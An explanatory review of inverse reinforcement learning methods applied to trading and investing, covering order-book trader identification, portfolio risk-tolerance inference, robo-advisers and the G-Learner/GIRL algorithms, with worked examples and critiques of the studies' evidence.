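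The 2008 formula is also risky to use in markets. It was exact for predictable dynamics, but for random dynamics Ziebart and colleagues assumed that the randomness had little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer show that the formula then implies a taste for risk. Suppose a trade adds or subtracts two units of reward with equal probability, while staying out gives zero. The 2008 formula averages exp(2) and exp(−2), which makes the trade 3.8 times as likely as staying out. The later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, averages the rewards before exponentiating, which makes the two choices equally likely. If a trader made the trade half the time, an observer using the 2008 formula would wrongly conclude that the trader disliked it.

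This didn't matter in the original application, because taxi drivers usually know where a turn leads. Ziebart and colleagues used more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh. On 7,403 test trips, the model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route. So the method can learn something from people's habits, but the gain was modest, and the roads were fixed and well mapped.

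### Keeping a range of rewards

Maximum entropy IRL returns one set of weights, even when others fit almost as well. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out, even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify a unique reward. Bayesian IRL instead gives a probability for each possible reward. It came a year before the taxi study, when Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed

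P(reward | records) ∝ P(reward) × P(records | reward)

The first term on the right is the prior, which describes what the observer believed before seeing the records. A trading desk that knew the usual range of b among its traders could include it here, which would narrow the wide interval in the buy-or-hold example. The second term again makes better actions exponentially more likely:

P(x | s, reward) ∝ exp(α · Q*(s, x))

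The parameter α measures confidence in the expert. Unlike the soft Q, Q* assumes that the expert will act optimally after the current action, so in this model a trader may make a mistake now but never plans to make one later.

Ziebart and colleagues criticised this kind of model because it can give equally good plans different probabilities. Suppose three routes are equally good, and two of them begin with the same turn. The Bayesian model splits its probability evenly between the two possible first turns, so the two routes that share a turn get 25% each and the third gets 50%. Maximum entropy IRL gives each route a third. In the taxi test, the most likely routes under a model with this action rule matched 77.3% of the distance, only 1.5 percentage points less than maximum entropy IRL.

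The full distribution usually has no formula, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, makes a small random change to the reward, checks whether the old policy is still optimal, and recalculates the policy only if it isn't. It then accepts or rejects the change according to how probable the new reward is. The accepted rewards show the range that fits the records. To minimize expected loss over that range, an agent can average the rewards and follow the best policy for the average.

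On random simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, this method recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's. The simulated experts were imperfect because some had stopped learning before reaching the best policy and others planned over a slightly shorter horizon than the problem's.

The Bayesian approach also explains the older methods. Ramachandran and Amir prove that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's method finds the most probable reward given a prior belief that most rewards are near zero. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) shows that most other early methods fit the same framework. A designer who uses the margin rule and its penalty is therefore making assumptions about the trader, even if unintentionally.

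The main drawback of Bayesian IRL is the amount of computation it needs, since the sampler may have to solve the planning problem thousands of times. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer wrote that researchers had shown Bayesian IRL working only in fairly simple environments. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces a faster sampler, ValueWalk, which explores possible values of Q and calculates the reward from them. This takes much less computation than solving for Q from each new reward.

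### Replacing the linear formula

The trading examples so far assume the observer knows the right features. If a trader is comfortable holding three units but strongly dislikes holding a fourth, no weight on squared inventory will describe that well. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) keeps the soft values and exponential choices but lets the reward be almost any smooth function of the features.

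A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Here it assumes that similar states have similar rewards, with similarity given by a kernel:

k(s, s′) = β · exp(−½ Σ Λⱼ · (difference in feature j)²)

The parameter β sets how much rewards vary overall, and each Λⱼ sets how much feature j matters. If Λ for the time of day is close to zero, two states that differ only in the time of day get nearly the same reward. The algorithm learns these parameters from the records, so the observer can supply a long list of features without knowing which are relevant.

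The method starts with provisional rewards at a set of reference states and uses the kernel to fill in the rewards everywhere else. It then calculates the soft values and the log-likelihood of the recorded actions, as maximum entropy IRL does. It adds a second score, which favours simpler kernels and rewards that fit them, and adjusts the provisional rewards and the kernel together to raise the total. The search can get stuck on a poor answer, so Levine and colleagues restarted it several times when they used a more complex kernel that allows sharp changes in reward.

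Levine and colleagues tested their Gaussian process method on a 32-by-32 grid of coloured objects. Being near one colour was bad unless a second colour was also close, which a weighted sum of distances can't express. With 16 or more example paths, the method consistently found rewards that led to policies as good as those from the true reward, and it also did well on new grids. Maximum entropy IRL did worse on both the original and the new grids. In a driving simulator, where people drove fast but slowed down near police, the Gaussian process method also came closer to the true reward. Levine and colleagues chose these tasks to be hard for linear methods, and they expect maximum entropy IRL to do about as well when the observer already has the right features.

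The same difference appears in a simulated market. In *Towards Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Limit Order Book Dynamics*, Roa-Vicens, Chtourou and colleagues (2019) created an artificial trader whose reward was either linear or a curved function that penalised inventory. Linear maximum entropy IRL recovered only the linear reward, while the Gaussian process recovered both.

A Gaussian process can also estimate how uncertain the reward is in each state. If a trader never held more than three units, the estimated reward for holding ten should be very uncertain. Levine and colleagues suggest that an agent could act conservatively by avoiding states where the reward is uncertain, and that the system could ask the expert for more examples in those states. A trading firm might have the agent hand decisions in those states to a person.

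But their algorithm doesn't do either of these things, because it uses only the average prediction. Its uncertainty estimate would also need changes before it could be used this way. The method treats the fitted rewards at the reference states as exact, so the formula gives zero uncertainty there. Some of those states were added at random and the expert never visited them, so the agent could be most confident about a reward for which it has no direct evidence. The estimate also leaves out errors in the market model. If the observer is wrong about the trader's price forecasts, the Gaussian process may fit a detailed reward, with little uncertainty, to a preference that the trader doesn't have.

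## What has been learned from order-book records?

Exchanges keep the most detailed trading records, because they log every order together with the account that sent it. Outsiders rarely see the account names, but regulators do. One group that used such records included Andrei Kirilenko, a former employee of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and three former CFTC contractors. The group wanted to recognise trading strategies, not to build a trading agent.

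### Recognising traders by their rewards

Regulators want to know which kinds of algorithm are active in a market and whether any of them are manipulative. An existing method, which Kirilenko had helped develop, sorted accounts by summary statistics such as daily volume and end-of-day position. It classed an account with high volume and little inventory, for example, as a high-frequency trader. A reward function might show how a trader reacts to changing conditions, which these daily statistics don't. A regulator could also give recovered rewards to simulated agents and see how their strategies interact in a crisis.

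The group began with a simulated version of the E-Mini S&P 500 futures market. In *Behavior based learning in identifying High Frequency Trading strategies*, Yang, Paddrik and colleagues (2012) inferred rewards with a linear method and used them to tell high-frequency trading from other strategies with more than 90% accuracy. But they could run the simulation until they had seen everything a strategy would do, which isn't possible with real traders. They also assumed that each strategy always took the same action in the same state, which real traders don't do.

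Yang, Qiao and colleagues (2015) therefore used real E-Mini records in *Gaussian Process-Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification*. The records covered 20 trading days and about 10,000 accounts a day, with every new order, change, cancellation and trade timed to the millisecond. The paper dates them to October 2012, but some of the listed dates fell on weekends that year. All the listed dates were weekdays in October 2010, so the trading probably took place then.

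The researchers rebuilt the order book from these messages and described each moment with five variables: the trader's inventory, and the imbalance between waiting buy and sell orders at each of the best, second-best, third-best and fifth-best prices. Each variable could be low, neutral or high, which gives 3⁵ = 243 states. "Low" and "high" meant more than 1.96 standard deviations below or above the average. This description is coarser than it sounds, because all five variables would be neutral about 77% of the time if they were independent and normally distributed.

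The trader could place or cancel an order in any of ten price ranges, or send a market order, which trades immediately at the best available price. The paper gives the number of possible actions as 22 when describing them and 30 later. It treats a large order as several one-unit actions in the same state.

The linear version used Ng and Russell's margin rule. It gave each state a single reward and assumed that the trader had one best action there. But in one state in the records, the most common action made up 26% of the recorded actions, the next 23%, and five others the rest. The linear version had to treat the most common action as the trader's policy and ignore the other six.

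The Gaussian process version, which Qiao and Beling had developed in 2011, gave a separate reward to each combination of state and action. It first converted the records into preferences, on the assumption that a trader prefers the actions seen in a state to those not seen there. The probability of preferring action x to action y is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ([Q(x) − Q(y)] / (√2·σ))

where Q is the value of taking an action, σ is the amount of noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x and y are equally valuable, the probability is 50%. If x is better by √2·σ, it is 84%. The method also favours rewards that make the observed actions about equally valuable. Because the Gaussian process fills in rewards from similar states, it can cope with a trader who visits only some of them.

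For the main test, Yang and colleagues took the ten accounts with the highest volume, divided each account's month into 80 two-hour windows, and inferred a reward function from each window. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to tell two accounts apart by their rewards, using 60 windows from each account, and tested it on the other 20 from each. They repeated this with 100 random splits for each of the 45 pairs of accounts.

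The classifier was right 60.4% of the time with linear rewards and 96.5% of the time with Gaussian process rewards, compared with 50% for guessing. It did worse than guessing on seven pairs with linear rewards, while its lowest accuracy on any pair with Gaussian process rewards was 80%. The paper's conclusion gives the difference between the two methods as 6%, but the difference in its results is 36 percentage points.

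The 96.5% figure probably overstates how well the method would recognise the same traders a month later. Each window overlapped with another by an hour, and in a random split about three-quarters of the test windows would overlap with a training window. The test windows also came from the same four weeks as the training windows.

It is also unclear how much the rewards contributed. The Gaussian process version may have done better than the linear version partly because it kept more detail about what the trader did, describing each window with up to 7,290 numbers instead of 243. The paper does not test the same classifier on a simple count of each action in each state. If that worked equally well, there would be no need to infer a reward.

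### The comparison with summary statistics

Yang and colleagues separately compared rewards with summary statistics. The summary rules had given only 36% of about 120 active accounts the same label throughout the month. The researchers grouped similar reward functions and used the summary rules to label the groups. They then checked the results against their own reading of plots of each account's daily volume and end-of-day position. The possible labels were "high-frequency" and "opportunistic", a category for traders who fit none of the narrower types.

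| Method | Correct among the ten largest accounts | Correct among ten random accounts from the largest 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary rules | 9 | 9 |
| Linear IRL | 9 | 10 |
| Gaussian process IRL | 10 | 10 |

The paper concludes that the reward-based method is "far superior", but the methods' results differ by one account in each group. Correctness was also judged by a visual reading of two summary statistics, so the exercise can't show that rewards reveal something those statistics miss.

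A simulation provides the correct trader labels, which are unknown for real accounts. In *Classifying and Clustering Trading Agents*, Wilinski, Goel and colleagues (2025) simulated an order book with 1,590 traders of 15 types and tried to recognise the types without IRL. They gave a support vector machine nine ordinary statistics, such as average order size and the share of orders cancelled. It identified every market maker in the test set, even after the researchers mixed each one's orders with those of two random traders. Recognising market makers may therefore not require a reward function.

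With the same nine statistics, the classifier identified none of the "fundamentalists", who traded on a private estimate of the asset's value. Adding nine features, covering price trends and the profit on trades made after that value changed, raised overall accuracy from 85% to 99%, but the classifier still found only 31% to 82% of the fundamentalists, depending on their type. Private forecasts therefore make traders hard to recognise, as well as making their rewards hard to infer. Wilinski and colleagues also found that grouping traders without labels, as Yang and colleagues had done using the traders' rewards, can give misleading results.

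### Why recognising a reward is easier than reusing it

A recovered reward can be wrong and still identify a trader. In the earlier inventory example, an observer who mistakes the trader's forecast of $6 a unit for $4 estimates λ, the dislike of inventory, at about 1 when the true value is about 1.6. The observer would make the same mistake every day, so the estimate would still help distinguish this trader from others.

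The mistake matters when someone trains an agent on the reward. Suppose the agent has the correct forecast of $6 but the wrong λ of 1. Ignoring fees, the agent's best inventory is three units, while the trader would hold two. A regulator who filled a simulated market with such agents could overestimate how much risk traders take. Yang and colleagues proposed training agents on the recovered rewards as future work, so their accuracy figures provide little evidence about whether the rewards are good enough for that.

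### Testing recovery when the true reward is known

Roa-Vicens and colleagues could test this because they wrote the expert's reward themselves. Their simulated order book has one price level on each side. At each step, three background traders each place one buy or sell order, and they are more likely to choose the side that had more orders before. The expert then decides how many of these orders to trade against on each side. A run ends after five steps, or sooner if the expert is more than five units long or short.

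The expert's linear reward is h, the number of orders it fills. Its non-linear reward is

r = 1 − exp(−α·(h − β·|inventory|))

where α sets the expert's aversion to risk and β sets the penalty for holding inventory. As an illustration, let α be 1 and β be 0.5. Filling three orders and ending with no inventory earns 0.95, while filling three and ending with four units earns 0.63. Filling only one order and ending with four units costs 1.72. A weighted sum of order volumes and inventory can't reproduce this pattern, partly because the penalty applies to both long and short positions.

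The study tried linear maximum entropy IRL, the Gaussian process method of Levine and colleagues, and a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions instead of single numbers. The Bayesian method first estimates a reward for each recorded state, then trains the network to predict those estimates from the state's features. States the expert visited more often count for more. The Gaussian process method does both steps together, which takes more computation.

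To score each method, Roa-Vicens and colleagues used the expected value difference:

EVD = true reward earned by the best policy − true reward earned by a policy trained on the recovered reward

If the best policy fills ten orders per run on average and the new policy fills nine, the EVD under the linear reward is 1. The researchers didn't compare the two reward functions directly, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour.

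Each method received between 512 and 16,384 recorded runs. The neural network and the Gaussian process recovered both rewards, while the linear method recovered only the linear one. The neural network did best on the non-linear reward as the number of runs grew. The paper shows the errors in a graph without listing exact values.

Nobody can calculate the EVD for a real account, because the true reward is unknown. Knowing the true reward also helps to find the cause of a failure. If the error stays high no matter how many runs a method learns from, the assumed formula is probably wrong. If the error keeps falling with more runs, the method probably needs more data.

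Other conditions also made the test easier, though. The observer knew the exact dynamics, the records contained everything the expert could see, and the expert traded optimally. The largest dataset had up to about 82,000 choices from one trader whose goals never changed. The new policy also traded in the same market that produced the records, and a low EVD in that market doesn't guarantee good decisions in others. Suppose a trader's true λ is 1 and the recovered λ is 0.9. With an expected gain of $4 and no fees, two units is the best inventory under both values, so the EVD is zero. If the expected gain rises to $4.80, the best inventory is three units under the recovered λ but still two under the true λ.

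*Adversarial recovery of agent rewards from latent spaces*, a December 2019 study, takes up the same problem with adversarial methods.

### Treating the whole market as one trader

Most researchers can't see which account sent an order, so some have treated the whole market as a single agent and inferred its reward from public data.

Hendricks, Cobb and colleagues applied maximum entropy IRL to one month of trading in 42 stocks on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange (*Inferring agent objectives at different scales of a complex adaptive system*, 2017). They sorted periods of trading into states by price change, volume, order imbalance and spread. They recorded the market's action as buying if prices rose on average over a period, and as selling if prices fell. They ran the analysis on periods of 5, 15, 30 and 60 minutes.

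States with narrow spreads had low rewards. Hendricks and colleagues suggest that narrow spreads leave fewer chances to profit. Similar conditions could have a positive reward at one time scale and a negative reward at another. The researchers say the results are hard to explain "without knowledge of the ground truth".

*An investor sentiment reward-based trading system using Gaussian inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (Yang, Yu and Almahdi, 2018) extends this idea into a trading system. The market is again the agent. Its state depends on recent returns and volatility, and its "action" is news sentiment, or how positive or negative the coverage is. Gaussian process IRL infers a reward from how sentiment and prices move together, and a periodically retrained support vector machine turns the result into trading signals.

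In backtests on the S&P 500 index and exchange-traded funds, the system beat various benchmark strategies and a few other signals based on news sentiment. It worked much better in volatile markets, but its results were sensitive to trading costs, which is a serious weakness in a system that reacts to news. A strategy that trades every day and pays 0.05% per trade loses about 12.6% a year to costs.

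A market probably doesn't have a reward in the sense that a trader does. Every purchase is also a sale, so a rising price doesn't mean that the market as a whole chose to buy. A wide spread is income for a market maker and a cost for someone in a hurry to trade, so no single reward for wide spreads can describe them both. The recovered reward could also change even if no trader's preferences did. If trend followers lose money and bargain hunters make it, bargain hunters will have more to trade with, and the market's behaviour will shift towards theirs. Treating news sentiment as the market's action is particularly odd, because the market doesn't choose its news coverage to bring about a later state.

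Halperin and colleagues nonetheless include "even the market itself" among the experts that IRL could learn from. This is computationally possible, because IRL will return a reward for any series of states and actions. That reward may be a useful summary of past patterns, which is how the sentiment system uses it. But while the backtest is evidence that these patterns helped to predict prices, it doesn't show that the market was pursuing a goal. An investor would also have little reason to give an agent the market's "reward", since it wouldn't include the investor's own attitude to risk.

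### Separating goals from beliefs

In 2026, several researchers worked on problems that these studies had left open, mostly without using full order-book records. The closest work is Qian and Yu's *Inferring Heterogeneous Private Valuations from Offline Market Data* (2026), which studies people trading in continuous double auctions, where buyers and sellers can post prices at any time, as in an order book. A bid alone doesn't show what the item is worth to the bidder. Someone who bids $8 may value the item at $9 and want to be fairly sure of getting it, or value it at $12 and accept the risk of missing out.

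Qian and Yu estimate each person's valuation and attitude to risk together. They first train a model to imitate the recorded bids and offers, and use it to simulate markets. An agent then uses reinforcement learning to learn how to trade in these markets while taking risk into account. Finally, they search for the valuations and risk preferences that best explain what each person did. On a large dataset, this method significantly reduced the error in inferring people's real valuations.

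That is stronger evidence than a test on simulated traders, because the bidders were human and there were true valuations to check against. The result may not carry over easily to shares or futures, whose value to a trader depends mostly on what other people will pay later. In those markets, a trader's valuation is largely a forecast, and the records don't contain true valuations.

*Zero-shot adaptation to order book dynamics* (2026) gives a formula that helps to show why forecasts cause so much trouble. It considers a market maker who wants to hold a target inventory θ and dislikes departures from it. With n for the inventory, the penalty expands to

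−λ(n − θ)² = −λn² + 2λθn − λθ²

The last term is the same whatever the trader does, so it can't affect the trader's choice. An observer who has estimated a weight w₁ on inventory and w₂ on squared inventory can therefore calculate λ = −w₂ and θ = −w₁/(2w₂). If the weights are 4 and −1, λ is 1 and the target θ is two units.

But 4n − n² is also the reward, before fees, of the trader in the running example, who had no target and expected the price to rise by $4. A trader hedging a client's position and a trader betting on a rise could therefore leave identical records. To tell them apart, an observer would need to know the trader's forecasts or see whether the apparent target changes with the price outlook.

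Another obstacle is the need for a model of the dynamics. Yang and colleagues had to estimate a 243-by-243 table of transition probabilities for each action. *Model-Free Inference of Investor Preferences* (Xu, 2026) uses relative entropy IRL, which doesn't require these probabilities. Xu estimates an investor's usual behaviour from the most similar recorded situations, which helps when data are sparse, and proposes statistical tests of whether the recovered reward is valid and robust. The method is for investors in general, not specifically for order books.

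*Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026) proposes filling a simulated order book with many artificial traders, each with its own persona. It lists IRL as one possible way to train them, but the training procedure it sets out is behavioural cloning and is labelled "candidate procedure, untested".

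## Can an investor's goals and risk tolerance be recovered from portfolio holdings?

Holdings reports show how an investor divided money between assets, but not every order the investor placed. These allocations can be enough to estimate the investor's risk tolerance if the observer knows what returns the investor expected. Goals, such as a target sum at retirement, are harder to infer because they affect a whole series of decisions. Only one of the studies below used real portfolios, those of seven mutual funds. The others used simulated investors or trained agents.

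### Inferring risk tolerance from one portfolio

Inverse optimisation is a close relative of IRL for single decisions. It assumes that the investor solved a known optimisation problem, and looks for the parameter that would make the observed portfolio the solution. Yu, Wang and Dong (2020), in *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization*, apply it to an investor who minimises

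½ · variance − r · expected return

Let r be the investor's risk tolerance. With one risky asset and cash, the best fraction to invest in the asset is r times its expected return, divided by its variance. In the earlier example, the asset had a mean return of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and the investor put 62.5% of the money in it. An observer could calculate that r = 0.625 × 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.5, which is the same preference as φ = 1. An observer who thought the investor expected a return of only 0.04 would get r = 0.625.

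The calculation is less informative when the investor reaches a limit on how much they can invest. If investors can't borrow, everyone with an r of 0.8 or more puts all their money in the asset. A fully invested portfolio therefore shows only that r is at least 0.8.

With many assets, Yu and colleagues use the conditions that any optimal portfolio must satisfy. They also let risk tolerance change over time, so they update r whenever they see a new portfolio. The new r minimises

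½ · (r − previous r)² + (k/√t) · (distance between the observed portfolio and the best one for r)²

Here t is the number of portfolios seen so far and k sets the speed of learning. If several values of r explain a portfolio equally well, the first term favours the one closest to the previous estimate.

This method recovered r almost perfectly from portfolios that the same formula had produced. A harder test used nine portfolios that trained agents had rebalanced daily from April 2019 to December 2020, with 10, 50 or 100 stocks and target returns of 10%, 20% or 30% a year. Agents with higher targets generally had a higher estimated r, but three of the nine estimates swung sharply around March 2020. Larger portfolios had a lower estimated r. Yu and colleagues think this was mostly a numerical effect of spreading the money over more assets, so r isn't comparable between portfolios of different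 sizes.

The test on real funds used quarterly holdings from March 2010 to December 2020 and estimated r for the last 24 quarters. It grouped the holdings into 11 industry sectors or five statistical factors, partly because the calculation took more than 1,000 seconds with over 1,000 assets. Ranking the funds by average r gave roughly the same order as ranking them by beta, which measures how strongly a fund moves with the market. The method can therefore recognise a riskier portfolio. This is weaker evidence about investors' preferences, because beta also describes the portfolio rather than the person who chose it.

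Two of the funds track the S&P 500, and their estimated r ranged from 0.2 to 0.5 when the researchers grouped holdings by sector. Index fund managers follow the index whatever their risk tolerance, so this variation must have come from market prices and from the researchers' estimates of return and risk.

Yu and colleagues suggest that an automated adviser could use r to place a client between an index fund and a riskier active fund. This use seems more reasonable than treating r as a fixed trait, because the adviser would compare portfolios under the same market conditions.

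### Asking clients to choose

A robo-adviser, or automated investment service, can also ask clients directly. Most use questionnaires, but these can be unreliable. Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues (2019), in *Robo-advising*, cite an experiment in which the same investors filled in six standard questionnaires and the results were only weakly correlated. The paper proposes asking clients to choose actual portfolios instead.

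Their client maximises expected return minus θ times variance, where θ is risk aversion. The best fraction in stocks is then

(expected stock return − risk-free return) / (2θ · variance)

In the simulated medium-volatility market, stocks earn 0.675 percentage points a month more than the risk-free asset, with a standard deviation of 4%. A client who chooses 40% stocks one month and 50% another has implied θs of about 5.3 and 4.2, which the adviser averages to get 4.7. After asking the client a set number of times in each type of market, the adviser stops asking and uses the average to invest for the client.

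Asking clients to choose takes their time, which Alsabah and colleagues value at 0.08% of the account per choice, based on an hour of the median US household's income and an average account of $37,500.

The test used simulated investors with a θ between 2.2 and 8.3, whose individual choices could reflect a θ up to 3 too high or too low. The adviser asked them to choose five times in each of three types of market. Within about two years, its clients did almost as well as they would have with an adviser who knew θ from the start. They also did better than investors who chose for themselves every month, even when choosing was free, because the adviser averaged out its clients' mistakes.

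Five answers give only a rough estimate of θ. For a client whose true θ is 5.2, the average of five answers has a standard error of about 0.8. Under the paper's general formula, finding θ to the nearest 0.1 with 95% confidence would require about 24,800 answers in each type of market. But in the medium-volatility market, an error of 0.8 would cost this client the equivalent of less than 0.005% a month, far less than the cost of answering another question. An adviser can therefore perform well with a rough estimate, so good performance is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

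The method assumes that clients are right on average in each type of market. Suppose a client panics and sells whenever the market becomes volatile, and later regrets it. The adviser would conclude that the client prefers to hold less stock in volatile markets, and would start selling on the client's behalf.

### Adding a goal: the G-Learner

People saving for retirement care about risk, but they also want to reach a target without contributing too much. *G-Learner and GIRL* (Dixon and Halperin, 2020) presents two algorithms for this problem. G-Learner computes an investment strategy from a given reward, while GIRL infers the reward from an investor's trades.

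The reward for each period is

R = −c − λ · E[(target − next value)²] − trading cost

Here c is the cash the investor pays in, "next value" is what the portfolio is worth at the end of the period, and E means the expected value. The weight λ, which stood for dislike of inventory in earlier examples, now measures dislike of missing the target. The trading cost grows with the square of each trade, at a rate set by ω. The target is

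target = (1 − ρ) · benchmark + ρ · η · current value

The parameter η is the growth the investor wants from the current portfolio, so 1.01 means 1% per period. The parameter ρ sets how much the target depends on that growth rather than on an outside benchmark.

Suppose an investor is $900 short of the target, λ is 0.001, and there are no returns, trading costs or later periods. Paying in another dollar subtracts one unit from the reward but reduces the penalty by 2λ times the remaining shortfall. These effects balance when the remaining shortfall is $500, so the investor pays in $400. If λ were 0.002, the investor would accept a shortfall of only $250 and pay in $650.

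The same λ also controls how cautious the investor is, because the expected squared gap between the portfolio's value and the target includes the variance of that value. The formula therefore can't describe an investor who badly wants to reach a target but doesn't mind volatility.

Squaring the gap between the portfolio and its target also penalises the investor for beating the target. Dixon and Halperin start with a version that penalises only shortfalls, then switch to the square because it is much easier to work with. To limit the problem, they suggest setting the target well above what the portfolio is likely to reach. The benchmark in their experiment compounds at 50%, which few savers would expect. In an illustration with no limit on contributions, the portfolio started at $1,000, and the expected payments rose to $1,416 in the last quarter and totalled about $18,000. A recovered target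 may therefore not be the sum the investor hopes to have.

To find the best trades, the G-Learner uses G-learning, which penalises departures from a reference policy. This policy, π₀, is an initial guess at how the investor trades. With s for the current holdings and u for the trades, both in dollars, the equations are:

G(s, u) = R(s, u) + γ · expected F(s′)

F(s) = (1/β) · ln Σ π₀(u | s) · exp(β · G(s, u)), summing over the trades u

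π(u | s) = π₀(u | s) · exp(β · [G(s, u) − F(s)])

G and F have the same roles as the soft values Q and V in maximum entropy IRL. The parameter β sets how far the investor will depart from the reference policy to earn more reward. If the observer splits "buy" into two equivalent kinds of order, the reference policy can give each half the original probability of "buy", which keeps the predicted odds of buying the same.

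The sum in the second equation is usually the hard part, because an investor with 100 assets has an endless choice of trades. Dixon and Halperin make it easy by choosing a Gaussian reference policy, under which trades follow a normal distribution. The calculation then works backwards:

1. In the last period there is no future to consider, so G is the reward, which is quadratic in the holdings and trades.
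2. A Gaussian multiplied by the exponential of a quadratic is another Gaussian as long as the quadratic curves downwards. The sum, which becomes an integral, therefore has an exact formula, and F is quadratic in the holdings.
3. One period earlier, G is the reward plus the discounted expected value of F, so it is quadratic too.
4. The same steps repeat until the calculation reaches the present.

Halperin and colleagues point out that quadratic rewards don't need a neural network, because the computer only has to update matrices of coefficients. The final policy is also Gaussian, and its average trade is a linear function of the holdings. Training took a few seconds for 100 assets. The shortcut depends on letting contributions vary freely, so a cap on contributions would require a numerical optimiser.

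In the $900 example, suppose the reference policy pays in nothing on average, with a standard deviation of $100. If β is 0.05, the G-Learner pays in $200 on average, halfway between the reference policy's average and the best payment. If β is 1,000, it pays in almost exactly $400 on average, with a standard deviation of 71 cents.

### Working backwards with GIRL

GIRL looks for the values of λ, η, ρ and ω that make the investor's trades most likely. Taking logs of the policy equation gives the log-likelihood

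L = Σ { ln π₀(u | s) + β · [G(s, u) − F(s)] } + log-probability of the market moves

where the sum covers every period of every trajectory. If the observer fixes the reference policy and the model of returns in advance, only the part with G and F depends on the reward. The algorithm is:

1. Collect the investor's holdings and trades, the benchmark, and the expected return on each asset in each period.
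2. Guess the four parameters.
3. Run the G-Learner with those parameters to get G and F.
4. Calculate the log-likelihood of the recorded trades.
5. Adjust the parameters in the direction that raises it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the parameters stop changing.

Dixon and Halperin tested GIRL on simulated trades. The investor was a G-Learner that started with $1,000 divided equally between 99 stocks and a bond and traded every quarter for seven and a half years. They simulated 1,000 price paths, in which expected returns only weakly predicted actual returns. GIRL needed about 200 rounds of adjustment.

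In *Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization with a Financial Goal*, Leukam, Koffi and Djagba (2025) later applied the same two algorithms to a simulated investor saving for a car over 25 quarters. They tried random parameters, kept the set that performed best, and tested whether GIRL could recover it.

| Parameter | True value, Dixon and Halperin | Recovered | True value, Leukam and colleagues | Recovered |
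|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ (dislike of missing the target) | 0.001 | 0.000987 | 0.002 | 0.0012 |
| η (desired growth) | 1.01 | 1.0912 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| ρ (weight on the current portfolio) | 0.4 | 0.406 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| ω (trading cost) | 0.15 | 0.149 | 1.1 | 1.01 |

In the first experiment, GIRL recovered three of the parameters to within 2%. The error in η was about 8%, which is serious because the investor wanted the portfolio to grow by 1% a quarter, or about 4% a year, and GIRL estimated 9% a quarter, or about 42% a year. The error has less effect on the portfolio's target value, which also depends on the benchmark. In the first quarter, when the benchmark and the portfolio were both worth $1,000, the true target was $1,004 and the recovered one was $1,037.

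Recovery was worse in the second experiment. The estimate of λ was 40% too low, which in the simple example above would raise the acceptable shortfall from $250 to about $417. The errors in η and ρ partly cancelled because the target depends on their product, which was estimated at 0.60 when the true value was 0.65.

Even so, the Sharpe ratio hardly changed, at 0.481 with the true parameters and 0.483 with the recovered ones. The differences between the two sets of parameters are better understood as errors than as the refinement Leukam and colleagues describe, because GIRL is designed to explain the trades, not to find parameters that earn more. As with the robo-adviser, a portfolio can perform well even if the reward behind it is wrong.

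Both tests were also easier than a real case would be, because the investor used exactly the reward formula that GIRL assumed, and GIRL was given the investor's expected returns. In the first experiment β was 1,000, so the investor's trades were probably much more consistent than a person's. The tests show that GIRL can find roughly the right parameters for an investor who chooses trades the way a G-Learner does. Neither study tested GIRL on a real investor, although researchers later reused the G-Learner in a study of fund managers.

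Dixon and Halperin suggest that a robo-adviser could use GIRL to imitate the best human investors, so that clients could match their performance. This seems optimistic, because the recovered reward would include an investor's attitude to risk but not their forecasting skill, and that attitude might not suit the client. The best performers in any period are also likely to include people who took large risks and were lucky.

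### Estimating risk aversion from gradients

GIRL has to re-solve the investor's whole problem for every new guess. *Reward Estimation of Risk Sensitive Agents via Gradient Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sandrelli, 2020), a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, avoids this by extending a different algorithm also named GIRL.

If an expert has already found the best policy, no small change to it can improve the result. For an expert who maximises the mean total return minus λ times its variance, this means that

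gradient of the mean − λ · gradient of the variance = 0

Suppose trading in slightly larger amounts would raise the mean at a rate of 2 and the variance at a rate of 4. An expert who is content with the current amounts must have a λ of 0.5. A neural network policy has thousands of parameters, so the algorithm chooses the λ that brings all the gradients as close to zero as possible. It can estimate the weights in the reward at the same time. The algorithm doesn't need a model of the market, but the observer has to know which measure of risk the expert uses, and either know the expert's policy or estimate it from the records.

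Sandrelli trained neural network agents with different levels of risk aversion to trade the S&P 500 index, using daily prices from the 1980s to 2019. The prices were real but the traders weren't. Each day, an agent could be long, short or out of the market. These are the results for the agents that penalised variance:

| True λ | Estimated λ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 15.3 |
| 20 | 21.2 |
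| 100 | 2.6 |

Sandrelli acknowledges that the estimates are imprecise but concludes that they put the agents in the right order. However, the order in the table is wrong, because the most cautious agent appears to be the second least cautious. The order was right for another set of agents, which penalised the variance of individual rewards instead of their total, but the estimates were still far off. For example, the method estimated a λ of 10 as 0.08 and a λ of 130 as 190.

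The method made similar errors in a simpler, fully simulated market, where it estimated a λ of 0.3 as 0.82. Sandrelli suggests that some agents had settled on a policy that was better than any similar policy but not the best overall. However, the gradient is also zero at such a policy, so the method should still work. Incomplete training or noisy gradient estimates seem more likely causes.

The thesis reports better results for the reward weights, but small errors in these can matter a lot. The reward was the value of the agent's position after each day's price move, minus its value before, minus a small fee, so the weights on the two values should be equal. For the agent with a λ of 1, the estimates were 0.5004 and 0.4996. This difference amounts to a bonus of about 0.16% for every day spent long, or roughly 40% a year, and an equal penalty for being short. An agent that learned from this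 reward would have a strong incentive to stay long, even if it expected prices to fall.

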